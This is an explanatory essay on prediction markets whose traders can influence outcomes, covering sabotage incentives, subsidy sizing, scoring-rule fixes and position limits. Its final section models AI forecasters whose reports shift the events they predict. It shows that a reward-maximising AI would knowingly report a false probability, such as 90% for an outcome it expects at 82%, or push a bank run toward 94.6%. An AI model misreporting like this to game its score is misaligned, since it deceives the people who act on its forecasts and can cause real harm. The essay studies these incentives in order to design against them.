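Ottaviani and Sørensen call it a social waste when traders' efforts cancel each other out, but they show that the pushes usually don't cancel completely. A push of a given size changes a probability most when it is near 50%, so the optimist in this example changes it more than the pessimist does with the same effort. They prove that when two traders are equally cautious, the net push moves the price toward 50 cents but never past it. A project with an 80% chance of success therefore becomes less likely to succeed once its staff start betting on it.

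That direction follows from measuring pushes in log-odds, which Ottaviani and Sørensen describe as one of many possible choices. The result could be different if effort changed the probability by the same amount whatever its starting value. The link between positions and pushes is more general, because it only requires that people gain from the outcome they have bet on. In a subsidised market, positions also grow with b, and an employee can build a large position even if no colleague disagrees with her.

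### Long shots and suspicion

A tamperer profits most from bringing about unlikely outcomes, because their shares are cheap. The table shows how much he can make at b = $100 if he is certain to bring about an outcome and buys shares in it until the price reaches 99 cents.

| Price before he buys | What he spends | His profit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | $391 | $68 |
| 20 cents | $438 | $160 |
| 5 cents | $455 | $299 |
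| 1 cent | $460 | $460 |

He spends a similar amount in every case, but makes nearly seven times as much on the 1-cent outcome as on the 50-cent one. He has little to gain from causing an outcome that people already expect.

Many outcomes are unlikely because they are hard to bring about, so the high profit from causing one is hard to earn. A tester can't easily delay a nearly finished project by a year. The dangerous outcomes are those that are unlikely only because nobody has a reason to cause them. For instance, an employee could delete a shared folder in a few seconds, and a market on whether a folder will disappear this month would give him a reason to.

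One reply is that the market will price in a tamperer traders know about. Suppose a late finish has a 5% chance if nobody tampers, but traders think there is a 30% chance that a saboteur is present, who would certainly cause one. They then bid "late" up to 33.5 cents, and the saboteur's profit falls from $299 to $108. If they were sure he was present, the price would be close to $1 before he could buy anything. Ottaviani and Sørensen's result supports this reply, since the price in their model reflects every push on the outcome and every piece of private information.

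All the traders in these models still tamper with the outcome. The share price reflects the tampering that everyone expects, but once traders own shares, they gain by making the outcome more likely. Pricing in tampering therefore reduces the profit from buying shares in order to tamper, but does not discourage people who already hold them.

The reply also depends on who trades first. A sponsor's market maker opens at whatever price the sponsor chose, and a saboteur can buy at that price if he trades before anyone who suspects sabotage. If there is no saboteur, the company is left with a forecast of 33.5% for an event with a 5% chance. Traders also can't safely treat sabotage as certain, because if "late" cost 95 cents, the suspected saboteur could buy cheap shares of "on time" and leave the project alone.

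### Paying people so that harm never profits them

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives nobody an incentive to act against the interests of the principal, here the company. They characterise all the proper scoring rules with this property.

For an event with two outcomes, the requirement is easy to work out. If the company wants the project finished on time, the rule must pay the forecaster at least as much for "on time" as for "late", whatever she reported. Otherwise there is some report after which she would prefer a delay. The quadratic reward from earlier fails this test for every report below 50%, but adding a flat $100 bonus for finishing on time fixes it:

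| Reported chance of finishing on time | Original reward: on time / late | With a $100 success bonus: on time / late |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 / $100 | $100 / $100 |
| 20% | $36 / $96 | $136 / $96 |
| 50% | $75 / $75 | $175 / $75 |
| 80% | $96 / $36 | $196 / $36 |

The bonus doesn't depend on her report, so she still does best by reporting what she believes. With any smaller bonus, someone who had reported 0% would earn more if the project were late. The bonus must also grow with the reward, so a reward 50 times larger would require a bonus of $5,000.

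The cost rises quickly with the number of forecasters. In a market version of this rule, a trader who moves the forecast from 100% to 0% is $200 better off if the project finishes late than if it finishes on time. To rule out sabotage in every case, the company would have to promise each trader a $200 bonus for an on-time finish, or $2,000 for ten traders. Without the bonuses, a market that opened at 50% would cost the company at most $25, however many people traded, because the intermediate scores cancel out.

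Shi and colleagues prove that a cost of this kind is unavoidable. With n agents, any principal-aligned mechanism must, in the worst case, pay on the order of n times as much as a mechanism without that property. They find a similar overpayment when the designer is unsure what the principal wants, and when agents can take only some actions. Because these are worst-case results, a company whose testers make small corrections could often manage with smaller bonuses. But it would have to predict how far the price could move, and the guarantee would fail if somebody discovered a disastrous bug.

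### When tampering costs nothing

Most sponsors don't pay such bonuses. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) introduced a small game that models an ordinary market whose traders jointly decide the outcome. *Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das, 2016) analysed the game more fully.

Alice and Bob will each cast a vote of 0 or 1, and a share pays the average of their votes in dollars. The votes could be students' ratings of a course, or they could represent whether two engineers do their part of the work on a launch. Each player has a private signal, also 0 or 1, which is the vote that player would cast without a market. The market opens at 50 cents. Alice trades first, then Bob may trade, and then they both vote. Bob stays out of the market with a known probability, and if he does, he votes honestly. There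 is no penalty for voting against one's signal.

If Alice pushes the price down, she will vote 0, because that can only increase her profit. Bob can infer this, so he knows her vote when he trades. He can vote 0 as well and push the price to zero, or he can vote 1, which makes the average vote one half, and push the price back to 50 cents.

Bob's choice depends on how far Alice moved the price. In a logarithmic market with b = $100, if she lowers it to 10 cents, Bob makes $10.54 by joining her and $51.08 by voting the other way, in which case she loses $51.08. If she stops at 20 cents, he makes $22.31 either way. Alice therefore stops at exactly 20 cents and Bob joins her, which Chakraborty and Das call a collusive equilibrium. She makes $47.00, and together they make $69.31, the most the sponsor can lose. Alice could instead move the price to 80 cents and vote 1. She chooses the direction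 based on which signal she thinks Bob has, in case he stays out and votes honestly.

The sponsor has spent its entire subsidy and learned almost nothing about the players' signals. The final price still matches the outcome exactly, because Bob moves the price to zero and then helps make the outcome zero. A company that judged the market by comparing final prices with outcomes would therefore rate it as perfectly accurate.

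The other kind of equilibrium is informative. If Bob is very unlikely to trade, Alice can't count on a partner, so she estimates how he will vote, chooses her own vote to match, and sets the price to the average vote she expects. For example, if she thinks there is an 82% chance that his signal is 0, and there is only a 2% chance that he will trade, she moves the price to about 10 cents. As long as her own signal affects her estimate of Bob's, anyone who knows the set-up can work out her signal from the price, even though she might not vote honestly.

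The probability that Bob stays out determines which equilibrium the game reaches. In the same example, where Alice is 82% sure of Bob's signal, prices are informative only if he is more than about 96% likely to stay out. If she is 52% sure, the threshold is about 83%. Under the logarithmic rule, the threshold never falls below 80%. Collusion is therefore the normal result in this game unless Bob almost certainly won't trade.

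The liquidity parameter b has no effect on the switch, because Alice and Bob compare one market profit with another, and doubling b doubles both. If tampering is free, a smaller subsidy reduces the sponsor's loss but does not make anyone behave better, and any subsidy, however small, is enough to corrupt the votes.

The game gives each trader half the control over the outcome, which makes collusion unusually easy. Chakraborty and Das sketch a version with extra voters who never trade and always vote honestly. It still has two kinds of equilibrium, but in the collusive one Bob's decision to join Alice now depends on his signal, so the price carries some information. This favours markets in which most of the people doing the work don't trade. But those people often have the best information, and it reaches the price only if the few who trade can predict what the others will do.

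### When loafing means giving up pay

Voting may involve no sacrifice, but an employee who stops working usually gives up something, even if only his manager's approval. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) adds this loss to a model of two employees, again called Alice and Bob, who work on a project and bet on whether it will succeed.

The project lasts two weeks. Each week Alice chooses high or low effort and then reports a probability of success in the market, and Bob does the same after her. Everyone sees the reports, but nobody sees anyone else's effort. The chance of success is the average of Alice's and Bob's shares of high-effort weeks, weighted by their influence, which is ν for Alice and 1 − ν for Bob. If they are equally influential, and Bob works hard both weeks while Alice never does, the project has a 50% chance. The market uses a quadratic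 scoring rule, and each week of high effort brings a payoff of size α, measured in the same units as the market score. Di and colleagues analyse one case in which this payoff is a net reward and another in which it is a net cost.

When high effort brings a reward, they find that the market changes nothing as long as

α > max{ (1 − ν)²/2, ν²/2 }

They also assume that α is at most 2. In this range, both employees work hard in both weeks and correctly report 100%. When high effort brings a net cost, both loaf, as they would have without a market, and correctly report 0%. This second result needs the same condition and also requires ν to be below one third, which excludes two employees with equal influence.

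The threshold for α is a ratio between what effort pays and what the market pays. Translating it into dollars for the $100 quadratic reward used earlier gives the bonus that each employee must get for a week of high effort:

| Influence of the two employees | Minimum weekly bonus, $100 rule | Minimum weekly bonus, reward 50 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | $6.25 | $312.50 |
| 25% and 75% | $14.06 | $703.13 |
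| 10% and 90% | $20.25 | $1,012.50 |

The threshold is highest when one employee has most of the influence, because that employee can do the most damage by loafing. It also rises in proportion to the stake. A company that pays its staff $50 a week more for working hard than for loafing easily meets the threshold at the smaller stake and falls short of it at the larger one in every row.

Suppose the price is 100% because everyone expects both employees to work. If Bob loafs in the second week, the true chance of success falls to 75%. By moving the price to 75%, he earns, on average, $100 times the square of the 25-point gap, or $6.25. A larger bonus makes this not worth doing.

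But Bob can do better if he loafs in both weeks and leaves the price at 100% until his last trade. The chance of success falls to 50%, so his last trade earns him $25 on average, and he gives up two weekly bonuses. With an $8 bonus, which is above Di and colleagues' threshold, he gains $25 on average and loses $16. The bonus would have to be more than $12.50 to remove this temptation.

Di and colleagues miss this strategy because they assume each employee reads the other's latest report as if the other were myopic, meaning that he or she cares only about the current round and so reports honestly in it. When Bob estimates the project's chances in the second week, he relies on Alice's latest report as though she knew how hard he had worked in the first. If he had secretly loafed, her report would be wrong and he would know it, but the equations leave that knowledge out. Di and colleagues acknowledge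 that their "stylized learning model" keeps the mathematics manageable but ignores some of the other agent's future actions, which may skew the results.

The same assumption affects their result when effort has no cost and no reward. They solve an example with equal influence and an opening price of 75%. Alice loafs in both weeks and Bob works in both, so the true chance of success is 50%. The successive reports are 50%, 87.5%, 68.75% and 81.25%. Di and colleagues conclude that the employees bluff, in line with earlier work on traders who plan ahead. However, Bob makes the last trade, so he has no later trade to prepare for. His final report is 31 points too high because he takes Alice's report at face value. If he had understood that Alice was loafing, he would have reported 50%.

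Di and colleagues extend the result for rewarded effort to four weeks. They argue that a large enough reward still keeps both employees honest, but they don't calculate how large, and they describe their simulations of longer projects as inconclusive. In the model, the employees are also indifferent to risk, and either both gain from effort or both lose by it. The logarithmic rule can't be used to check the result, because it gives an infinite penalty to a report of 0% or 100% that turns out to be wrong. The exact thresholds are therefore not a safe guide to setting pay. A more reliable conclusion is that the reward for good work has to grow with the stake in the market and cover all the harm someone can do between trades.

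### Capping what anyone can win from failure

Raising everyone's pay is an expensive way to make a market safe, but employees often already stand to gain a good deal from success. Hanson's chapter on foul play, introduced in the first section, uses this existing stake to set a position limit, a cap on how much one participant can gain from a given outcome.

In his example, an employee expects to gain at least $200 in professional reputation if the project finishes on time. The company judges that a gain of $100 is enough to ensure that he won't harm the project. It can therefore let him bet away the other $100. Starting with no bets, he may pay $50 for an asset that pays $100 if the project misses its deadline:

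| | Project on time | Project late | Gain from finishing on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the bet | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| With the bet | $150 | $50 | $100 |

The $50 price doesn't affect his incentive, because he has paid it whether the project is late or on time. At 10 cents a share, the same 100 shares of "late" would cost him $10, and he would still be $100 better off if the project finished on time. The company therefore has to limit how many shares he holds, not just how much he spends. With a $50 spending limit and shares at 10 cents, he could buy 500 shares and would then be $300 better off if the project finished late.

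A cap like this limits the reward for sabotage, however large b is. This employee can gain no more than $100 from "late" shares, while a larger b still makes it more expensive for a manager to distort the price. But the cap also limits how much the employee can reveal. At b = $100, buying 100 shares of "late" moves the price of "on time" from 50 to 27 cents. At b = $1,000, it moves the price only to 47.5 cents, and it would take 14 such employees to bring the price down to 20 cents. At b = $71,400, the value needed to protect a forecast from a $500 bonus in the previous section, it would take 990 employees.

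Employees with no stake in the project are another problem, because holding even one share of "late" would make them prefer a delay. Hanson suggests giving them an explicit bonus for completion and letting them trade it down to zero, or up as far as they like. This resembles the success bonus that makes a scoring rule principal-aligned. It can be much smaller, because the limit at zero restricts how much each employee can bet against the project, but the company still has to pay a bonus to every employee who needs one.

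The company must also estimate what the project's success is worth to each employee. It can't fully rely on their answers, because an employee who says that his reputation depends on the project can bet more against it. Hanson also warns about people who trade through several accounts, or who share interests with others whose bets the company should limit too. A tester who has reached her betting limit could ask a friend in another department to buy more shares and split the winnings.

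Finally, letting people buy unlimited shares of "on time" assumes that nobody can do harm by trying to make the project punctual. A tester with a large bet on "on time" might hide a serious bug until after the release. The manager who wants to show executives 80% can also buy as much as he likes, while everyone who might correct him is limited to 100 shares of "late". At b = $10,000, bringing the price of "on time" back from 80 to 20 cents takes about 27,700 shares of "late", or 277 employees buying the maximum. The company could exempt traders who have no influence over the schedule, since they can't cause a delay to profit from it, but they would need to know enough about the project to recognise that the price was wrong.

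## Whether a safe range of stakes exists: a worked model

Raising b in Hanson's logarithmic market maker makes a false price more expensive to create and sabotage more profitable. Whether any value of b prevents both depends on how much a manipulator gains from the false price and how much a tamperer must spend to change the event. The calculation below illustrates how the two limits on b combine, using invented dollar amounts. It is not a published theorem.

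### Three limits on one number

The company again runs a market on whether its project will finish on time. Both outcomes open at 50 cents, and the true probability is also 50%. The project manager gains V if executives see a price of at least r for "on time". The tester can guarantee that the project finishes late at a cost of c, which includes her risk of losing her job. An analyst can spend k on research that will change his estimate to either 80% or 20%.

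By pushing the price from the true probability p to r, the manager loses b × KL(p, r) on average, the same cost that Chen and colleagues weigh against an outside payoff. He does better to leave the price alone if

b > V / KL(p, r)

The tester can buy shares of "late" and then delay the project. If "late" costs p₀ when she starts, her profit approaches b ln(1/p₀) as she buys the price up towards $1. She does better to leave the project alone if

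b < c / ln(1/p₀)

The analyst's expected profit is b times the average divergence between his estimate after the research and the opening price. A LessWrong post, *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, derives the general result, expressing the average divergence as the mutual information, I, between the research and the event. The research therefore pays for itself when b > k / I.

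| Person | Amount at stake | Divisor | Limit on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, who wants to show 80 cents | V = $1,000 | KL(0.5, 0.8) = 0.223 | above $4,481 |
| Analyst | k = $500 | I = 0.193 | above $2,594 |
| Tester | c = $5,000 | ln 2 = 0.693 | below $7,213 |

Any b between about $4,480 and $7,210 satisfies all three. At b = $6,000, the manager would lose $1,339 to gain $1,000, the analyst expects to earn $1,156 from $500 of research, and the tester would make at most $4,159 from a delay that costs her $5,000.

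If the manager's gain doubles to $2,000, his limit rises to about $8,963, which is above the tester's limit of $7,213, and no safe value is left. The company then has to choose which failure to accept. Below $7,213 only the manager lies, above $8,963 only the tester delays the project, and between those values both happen.

A safe range exists only if

max{ V / KL(p, r), k / I } < c / ln(1/p₀)

Since b does not appear in this condition, a sponsor can't create a safe range by changing how much it spends. For a safe range to exist in this example, sabotage has to cost more than 3.1 times what the false price is worth to the manager, and more than 3.6 times what the research costs. The most the sponsor can lose if "late" occurs is b ln(1/p₀), so the tester's limit means that the sponsor should never risk more on an outcome than it would cost someone to cause it.

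Small lies are the hardest to fit into the range. The next table keeps c at $5,000 and shows how large V can be before the range disappears:

| False price the manager needs | Largest V that leaves a safe range |
|---|---|
| 55 cents | $36 |
| 60 cents | $147 |
| 70 cents | $629 |
| 80 cents | $1,610 |
| 95 cents | $5,990 |

A company that would act differently at 55 cents than at 50 therefore has almost no protection from this market, while one that acts only on extreme prices has considerable protection. In the voting game of Chakraborty and Das, tampering is free, so c is zero and the range is empty for any positive V. The range is also empty for the manipulator in Huang and Shoham, who ignores losses.

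Even where a safe range exists, the company may not want to pay for it. The smallest safe subsidy in the example puts $3,106 at risk, and a sponsor like the farmer in Tetlock and Hahn would not risk that much if better decisions were worth less than that to her.

### When the price moves

The tester's limit holds only at the opening price. If the analyst's research lowers the price of "late" to 20 cents, someone who can still force a delay for $5,000 gains up to b ln 5, so b has to stay below $3,107. That is less than the $4,481 needed to deter the manager if the analyst had done no research.

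At b = $4,481, sabotage is unprofitable only if forcing a delay costs at least $3,106 when "late" is at 50 cents, $7,212 at 20 cents and $13,424 at 5 cents. A fixed b is therefore safe throughout only if unlikely outcomes are also expensive to cause. The LessWrong post on the subsidy parameter suggests reducing b once key information becomes public, because the sponsor then gets that information for free. Reducing b would also shrink the reward for sabotage but make the price cheaper to distort.

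### Partial influence

Few people can force an outcome, so suppose the tester can only raise the chance of a delay from p₀ to p₀ + Δ. If she starts with no shares, she buys until the price reaches the new probability and expects to earn b × KL(p₀ + Δ, p₀). For small Δ, this profit is roughly proportional to Δ², just as the cost of a small lie is roughly proportional to the square of its size.

She gains much more if she already has a position. Suppose the price of "late" was 20 cents and she honestly bought shares until it reached 50. For a market with two outcomes, *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) gives the number of shares as b times the change in log-odds. At b = $6,000 she holds 8,318 shares, so each percentage point added to the probability of "late" is worth $83 to her.

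| Increase in the chance of a delay, from 50% | Profit if she starts with no shares | Gain on 8,318 shares she already holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $1 | $83 |
| 5 points | $30 | $416 |
| 10 points | $121 | $832 |
| 50 points | $4,159 | $4,159 |

In *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets*, Nechepurenko (2026) points out that borrowed money enlarges a position, while the cost of bribing someone or interfering with the event may stay the same.

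A holder can also buy more shares before she acts, so the two columns add up. If ℓ is the change in log-odds that she has already bought, her limit is

b < c / ( ℓΔ + KL(p₀ + Δ, p₀) )

Suppose a 10-point push costs her $500. With no shares, she is tempted only if b is above about $24,800. With the shares she bought between 20 and 50 cents, she is tempted if b is above $3,150, which leaves no safe range. Someone with weak influence is therefore fairly harmless before trading, but a sponsor has to set b for people who already hold shares, who will often be the informed insiders the market was meant to attract.

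The tester also needs cash to collect the full profit. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) gives the cost of moving a price from p₀ to p₁ as b ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)), which grows without limit as p₁ approaches $1. But the last few cents add little profit. At b = $6,000, a tester with $6,000 and no existing shares can buy "late" from 50 up to 82 cents and earn $2,939, about 71% of what she could make with unlimited money.

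### If rivals are slow to correct the price

The manager's limit assumes that he holds his shares until the project ends. If the market maker charges no fees, he can instead buy shares until the price reaches 80 cents, wait for the executives to see it, and get all his money back by selling before anyone else trades. He loses money only if other traders correct the price before he sells or the market closes while he still holds the shares.

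Suppose rivals have brought the price from r down to s by the time he can sell. He then sells until the price is back at p and holds the rest, and his expected loss is b × [KL(p, r) − KL(p, s)]. If rivals have moved the price halfway back to p, to 65 cents, b must exceed $5,682 instead of $4,481. If the price is still above about 70 cents, b must exceed the tester's limit, so no value of b is safe.

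Other traders can be slow to correct a manipulated price. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran an experiment in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where users could donate their winnings to charity. They bet to move prices up or down by 5 points at random, and left some markets alone for comparison. Other traders partly reversed the changes, mostly in the first week, but the effects were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders were harder to move. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the small shifts may have lasted because the new prices looked plausible. If so, that is a problem for a sponsor, because small shifts also cost the least to make.

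Other traders may treat the false price as evidence. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated election markets containing a rich trader with a biased view. The price moved in proportion to that trader's share of the money in the market, and the distortion was larger and lasted longer when other traders followed the price or were slow to learn.

Fast correction helps the sponsor because the manager can't sell his shares back at the false price and the executives are less likely to see it. If the executives look at a random time and have only a 50% chance of seeing the false price, the manager's expected gain falls from $2,000 to $1,000, which restores the original range.

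### Other people's money and other markets

In a market with ordinary bettors, the tester can win their money as well as the sponsor's. If colleagues would lose $2,000 to her in direct bets, she gains up to b ln 2 + $2,000, so b has to stay below $4,328. That is just under the lower limit set by the manager's case, so no value of b is safe. If they would lose $5,000 to her, her winnings would cover the cost of sabotage even without a subsidy. Careless bettors also reward research, as the manipulator does in Hanson and Oprea's model, so the sponsor could offer the analyst a smaller subsidy, but the bettors' money would still tempt the tester to tamper.

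Bets in other markets have similar effects. If the manager holds a contract in another market that pays $1,000 when this price reaches 80 cents, V rises from $1,000 to $2,000 without the company knowing. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found signs of this pattern in five-minute bets on the price of Bitcoin, which traders could win by buying or selling Bitcoin just before the bet settled.

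Running the same question on two sites doesn't help either. *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* (Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi, 2026) shows that when traders keep prices equal across several automated currency exchanges, the cost of distorting the price depends only on the exchanges' total depth. Logarithmic markets that share a price behave the same way, since their values of b add up. The profit from forcing the outcome adds up too, so a sponsor has to compare the total profit across all markets on the question with the same c.

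### Accounts, partners and unknown costs

If nothing restricts the size of a position, using several accounts does not change these limits, because ten small trades earn the same in total as one large trade, as in Hanson's 2007 paper.

The need for partners matters more. If a delay takes two people and each would want $5,000 for the risk, c is $10,000 and the tester's limit doubles. This protection weakens if the partners can cooperate safely. Chakraborty and Das's two players cooperate through the market price, without having to talk.

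The manager and the tester could be the same person. A manager who can force an on-time finish by skipping tests gets the reward for a false price as well as the trading profit, so his limit is (c − V) / ln(1/p₀). With the original figures, this limit is $5,771, which narrows the safe range. No safe stake remains once V exceeds about $1,218, compared with $1,610 when the roles are separate.

All of this assumes the company knows V and c, but it can only estimate them. The original range runs from $4,481 to $7,213, a ratio of 1.6. A b of about $5,690 leaves a margin of only 27% at each end. If V is really $1,270 and c is really $3,937, no value of b is safe. The market also has to deter both the most strongly motivated manager and the tester who can cause a delay most cheaply. Each new participant can therefore narrow the range, but also makes it more likely that someone will correct a false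 price.

### Changes that widen the range

A higher c raises the tester's limit but doesn't change the other two. If the false price is worth $2,000, sabotage has to cost at least $6,213 for the market to be safe. One way to raise c is better pay for good work, as modelled by Di and colleagues. Another is to make saboteurs more likely to be caught. The first precaution in a post on Overcoming Bias is to let investigators subpoena trading records. If the company had a 50% chance of catching the tester and took back her winnings when it did, she would expect to keep only half her profit, and her limit would double to $14,427 before counting any further punishment. Nechepurenko notes that larger positions can even make influence less profitable if the risk of detection rises fast enough with their size.

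The people who decide how a market settles can have a particularly low c, because they may only need to misreport the result. *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (2016) studies markets in which these arbiters can also bet. A larger budget for each arbiter makes misreporting more profitable, while more trading or a higher fee brings in revenue that can fund rewards for honest reports. Dai and colleagues found that basing settlement on an average over time can also make the result more expensive to distort.

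A position limit caps the tester's profit without lowering b. Suppose the false price is worth $2,000 to the manager, so the company sets b at $9,000 and limits everyone to 10,000 shares. The tester can buy 10,000 shares of "late" for $6,323 and gain $3,677 by delaying the project, which is less than her $5,000 cost. An analyst whose research points to 80% can still move the price to 75 cents and expects to earn $1,677, well above his $500 cost. In this example, the limit restores a safe range and leaves the price only about 5 cents short of the analyst's estimate.

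It fails if the tester opens a second account, because holding 20,000 shares raises her gain to $5,312, enough to make the delay worthwhile. Nechepurenko therefore recommends applying limits to combined holdings across linked accounts and related contracts. Tighter limits would leave a larger safety margin but might make prices less accurate. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that in 2024, prices on PredictIt, which limits each trader to $850, were less accurate than prices on exchanges without such caps. This fits the idea that limits keep well-informed traders from setting the price, but a comparison of a few exchanges around one election is weak evidence.

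The company can also split the question. Suppose the project has two components, and executives look at the average price of two markets, one for each component, each with b = $4,500. The cheapest way for the manager to raise the average to 80 cents is to raise both prices to 80 cents, which costs him $2,008, as it would in a single market with b = $9,000. But a tester who can delay only one component gains at most $3,119, less than her $5,000 cost. Splitting the question doubles the total subsidy the company can safely offer.

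If executives used the median price instead of the average, a manager with many components could raise it to 80 cents for about half as much money, because he would need to move only about half the markets. Müller and colleagues also find that medians are less expensive than averages to distort by small amounts. In their exchanges, though, averages can be easy to distort by large amounts, because an attacker can concentrate on a single exchange. That doesn't work in the logarithmic market, where each further cent away from the true probability costs more than the last.

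Splitting the question into too many components would remove the incentive to do research. The analyst expects to earn $867 per component in two markets with b = $4,500, but only $173 per component if the company spreads the same subsidy over ten. Unless research on each component is also much cheaper, he will stop doing it. The components must also be hard to influence together. If one tester can delay both components by breaking a shared server, she gains up to $6,238 at the same $5,000 cost, so splitting the question does not deter her.

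## Models of AI predictors: when the size of the reward matters and when only its shape does

The limits on b in the worked market came from dollar amounts that did not grow with b: the value of a false price, the cost of research and the cost of sabotage. An AI predictor may face none of these. It may have no bonus to protect and no access to the project, and affect the event only through people who act on its forecast. In that case, multiplying its reward does not change which report earns it the most.

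### A forecast that moves its own target

Suppose the company asks an AI for the probability that the project will finish on time, and pays it by the $100 quadratic rule from the first section. Staff work harder when the forecast is good, because executives then promise the date to customers. Each extra point in the forecast raises the true probability by 0.2 points. A report of p therefore makes the true probability

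f(p) = 0.64 + 0.2p

A report of 80% leads to a true probability of 80%, so 80% is the fixed point, the prediction that is still correct after people have reacted to it.

| Report | True probability after people react | Average reward, $100 rule | Average reward, 50 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | $82.20 | $4,110 |
| 80% | 80% | $84.00 | $4,200 |
| 90% | 82% | $84.60 | $4,230 |
| 100% | 84% | $84.00 | $4,200 |

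The AI earns most by reporting 90%, even if it knows that the true probability will then be 82%. Raising the true probability from 80% to 82% makes the outcome easier to predict, which earns it an extra $1.24 on average, while the 8-point error costs it 64 cents.

The general result takes a few lines. Let G(p) be the average score for reporting p when p is true, and let g(p) be the slope of G. Under any proper scoring rule for two outcomes, a report of p when the true probability is q earns on average

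G(p) + g(p)(q − p)

If the report changes the true probability, q becomes f(p). Setting the slope of the whole expression to zero gives

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p) = 0

and therefore

f(p) − p = −g(p)f′(p) / g′(p)

Here f′ and g′ are the slopes of f and g. For the quadratic rule, in units of $100, g(p) is 2p − 1 and g′(p) is 2. The equation becomes 0.64 − 0.8p = −0.1(2p − 1), so p is 0.9. A reward 50 times larger multiplies both g and g′ by 50, but the 50s cancel, so p is still 0.9.

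The term g(p) is also how much more the AI receives if the project is on time than if it is late. At a report of 80%, that difference is $60. The AI therefore has the same stake in the outcome as an employee holding 60 shares of "on time", except that it can influence the outcome in its favor just by changing its forecast. A larger reward increases what the AI gains from that influence and what it loses from the error in the same proportion, so the reward's size cancels out, much as b did in Chakraborty and Das's voting game.

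The success bonus that protects a scoring rule against sabotage makes this problem worse. With an extra $100 for finishing on time, an AI that reports 80% earns $160 more from success than from failure, and its best report is 100%. If people reacted in the opposite direction, so that f(p) = 0.96 − 0.2p, the fixed point would still be 80%. Under the original rule, however, the AI would report about 76% to raise the true probability to 81%.

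An AI trained only on past events can't improve its score by influencing them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists four ways an AI could still come to steer outcomes. It might search for the report with the highest expected score. Competition between AIs might favour steering. An AI trained on history might carry the aim of scoring well into a setting where it has influence, or developers might build powerful AIs by some method other than gradient updates, the small corrections that current training makes. The models in this section assume that the AI knows f and picks the highest-scoring report. They therefore describe what a reward encourages, but a particular AI may not respond to that incentive.

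### When the size matters again

The cancellation fails if the AI also faces a penalty that does not grow with the score. Suppose the penalty for misreporting is K(p − f(p))². This might be a fine, or it might represent a trained reluctance to state what the AI doesn't believe.

For two outcomes, the quadratic score used by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, equals 1 minus twice the squared gap between the report and the outcome. If a stake of s multiplies that score, the best report in the software example is

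p = 0.8 + 0.1 × s / (s + 0.53K)

The $100 rule corresponds to s = $50, plus a flat $50 that doesn't affect the report.

| Stake compared with K | Best report | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| s = 10K | 89.5% | 81.9% |
| s = K | 86.5% | 81.3% |
| s = 0.1K | 81.6% | 80.3% |
| s = 0.01K | 80.2% | 80.0% |

This AI becomes more honest as the stake shrinks, whereas the project manager in the market became more honest as b grew. An AI could have both problems if it also gained V × p from an outside incentive to report a high number. If V is less than 0.128K, a smaller stake always brings the report closer to 80%. If V is greater, the best report is above 90%, and a larger stake brings it down towards 90% but never below. A sponsor therefore needs to know which incentive is stronger before deciding whether to raise or lower the stake. A developer also needs to know whether the training method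 rescales rewards, since that could undo the change.

### Changing the shape

Without such a cost, a sponsor can still reduce the error by choosing a different formula. Under the logarithmic rule, the AI in the software example gets its highest expected score by reporting 85.5%, which makes the true probability 81.1%. The error falls from 8 percentage points to 4.4.

The sponsor can reduce the error further. By the equation for the best report, the error is the slope of f times g/g′, so she wants a rule that keeps g/g′ small at every probability. If g(p) = exp(kp), the ratio is 1/k everywhere. With k = 20 and a slope of 0.2, the error is at most one percentage point. Oesterheld and colleagues use such exponential rules to prove that, for two outcomes, a sponsor who knows a limit on the AI's influence can make the error as small as she likes.

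But the exponential rule makes the stakes very uneven across probabilities. The AI's loss from a small error is proportional to g′(p), which for k = 20 is 28 times as large at a probability of two thirds as at one half. Cutting the maximum error to half a percentage point raises that ratio to 786, and a tenth of a percentage point raises it to about 300 trillion. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the stakes vary exponentially under every scoring rule with such a guarantee. They point out that nobody would realistically pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. An AI trained on such a score might also be much worse at predicting probabilities near one half. Multiplying the whole score by a constant still has no effect, but the relative size of the reward at different probabilities now matters a great deal.

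Even this remedy fails with three or more outcomes, because Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can then guarantee an arbitrarily small error. When the AI has a small influence on the outcome, the smallest error a sponsor can guarantee is at least proportional to that influence. The impossibility result applies to forecasts of a release date, since these have many possible outcomes.

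One simulation examined how large errors might be when a prediction has five outcomes. It generated 1,000 random linear reactions to a forecast and found the best report under the quadratic rule for 948 of them; the other 52 took too long to compute. The average distance between the report and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, about the same as wrongly moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The report's average distance from the fixed point was 0.152. The location of the fixed point affected the error more than the strength of the AI's influence did. Because the reactions were random, these averages don't predict how large errors will be in practice, but they show that large errors can occur without a carefully chosen example.

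A forecast can also do serious harm when there are several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the AI reported 10%, 60% or 90%, the true probability of a run would match the report. By their formula, an AI paid under the quadratic rule would do best to report 100%, which raises the true probability to 94.6%. It would earn $94.60 on average under the $100 rule, compared with $91 for an honest report of 10%.

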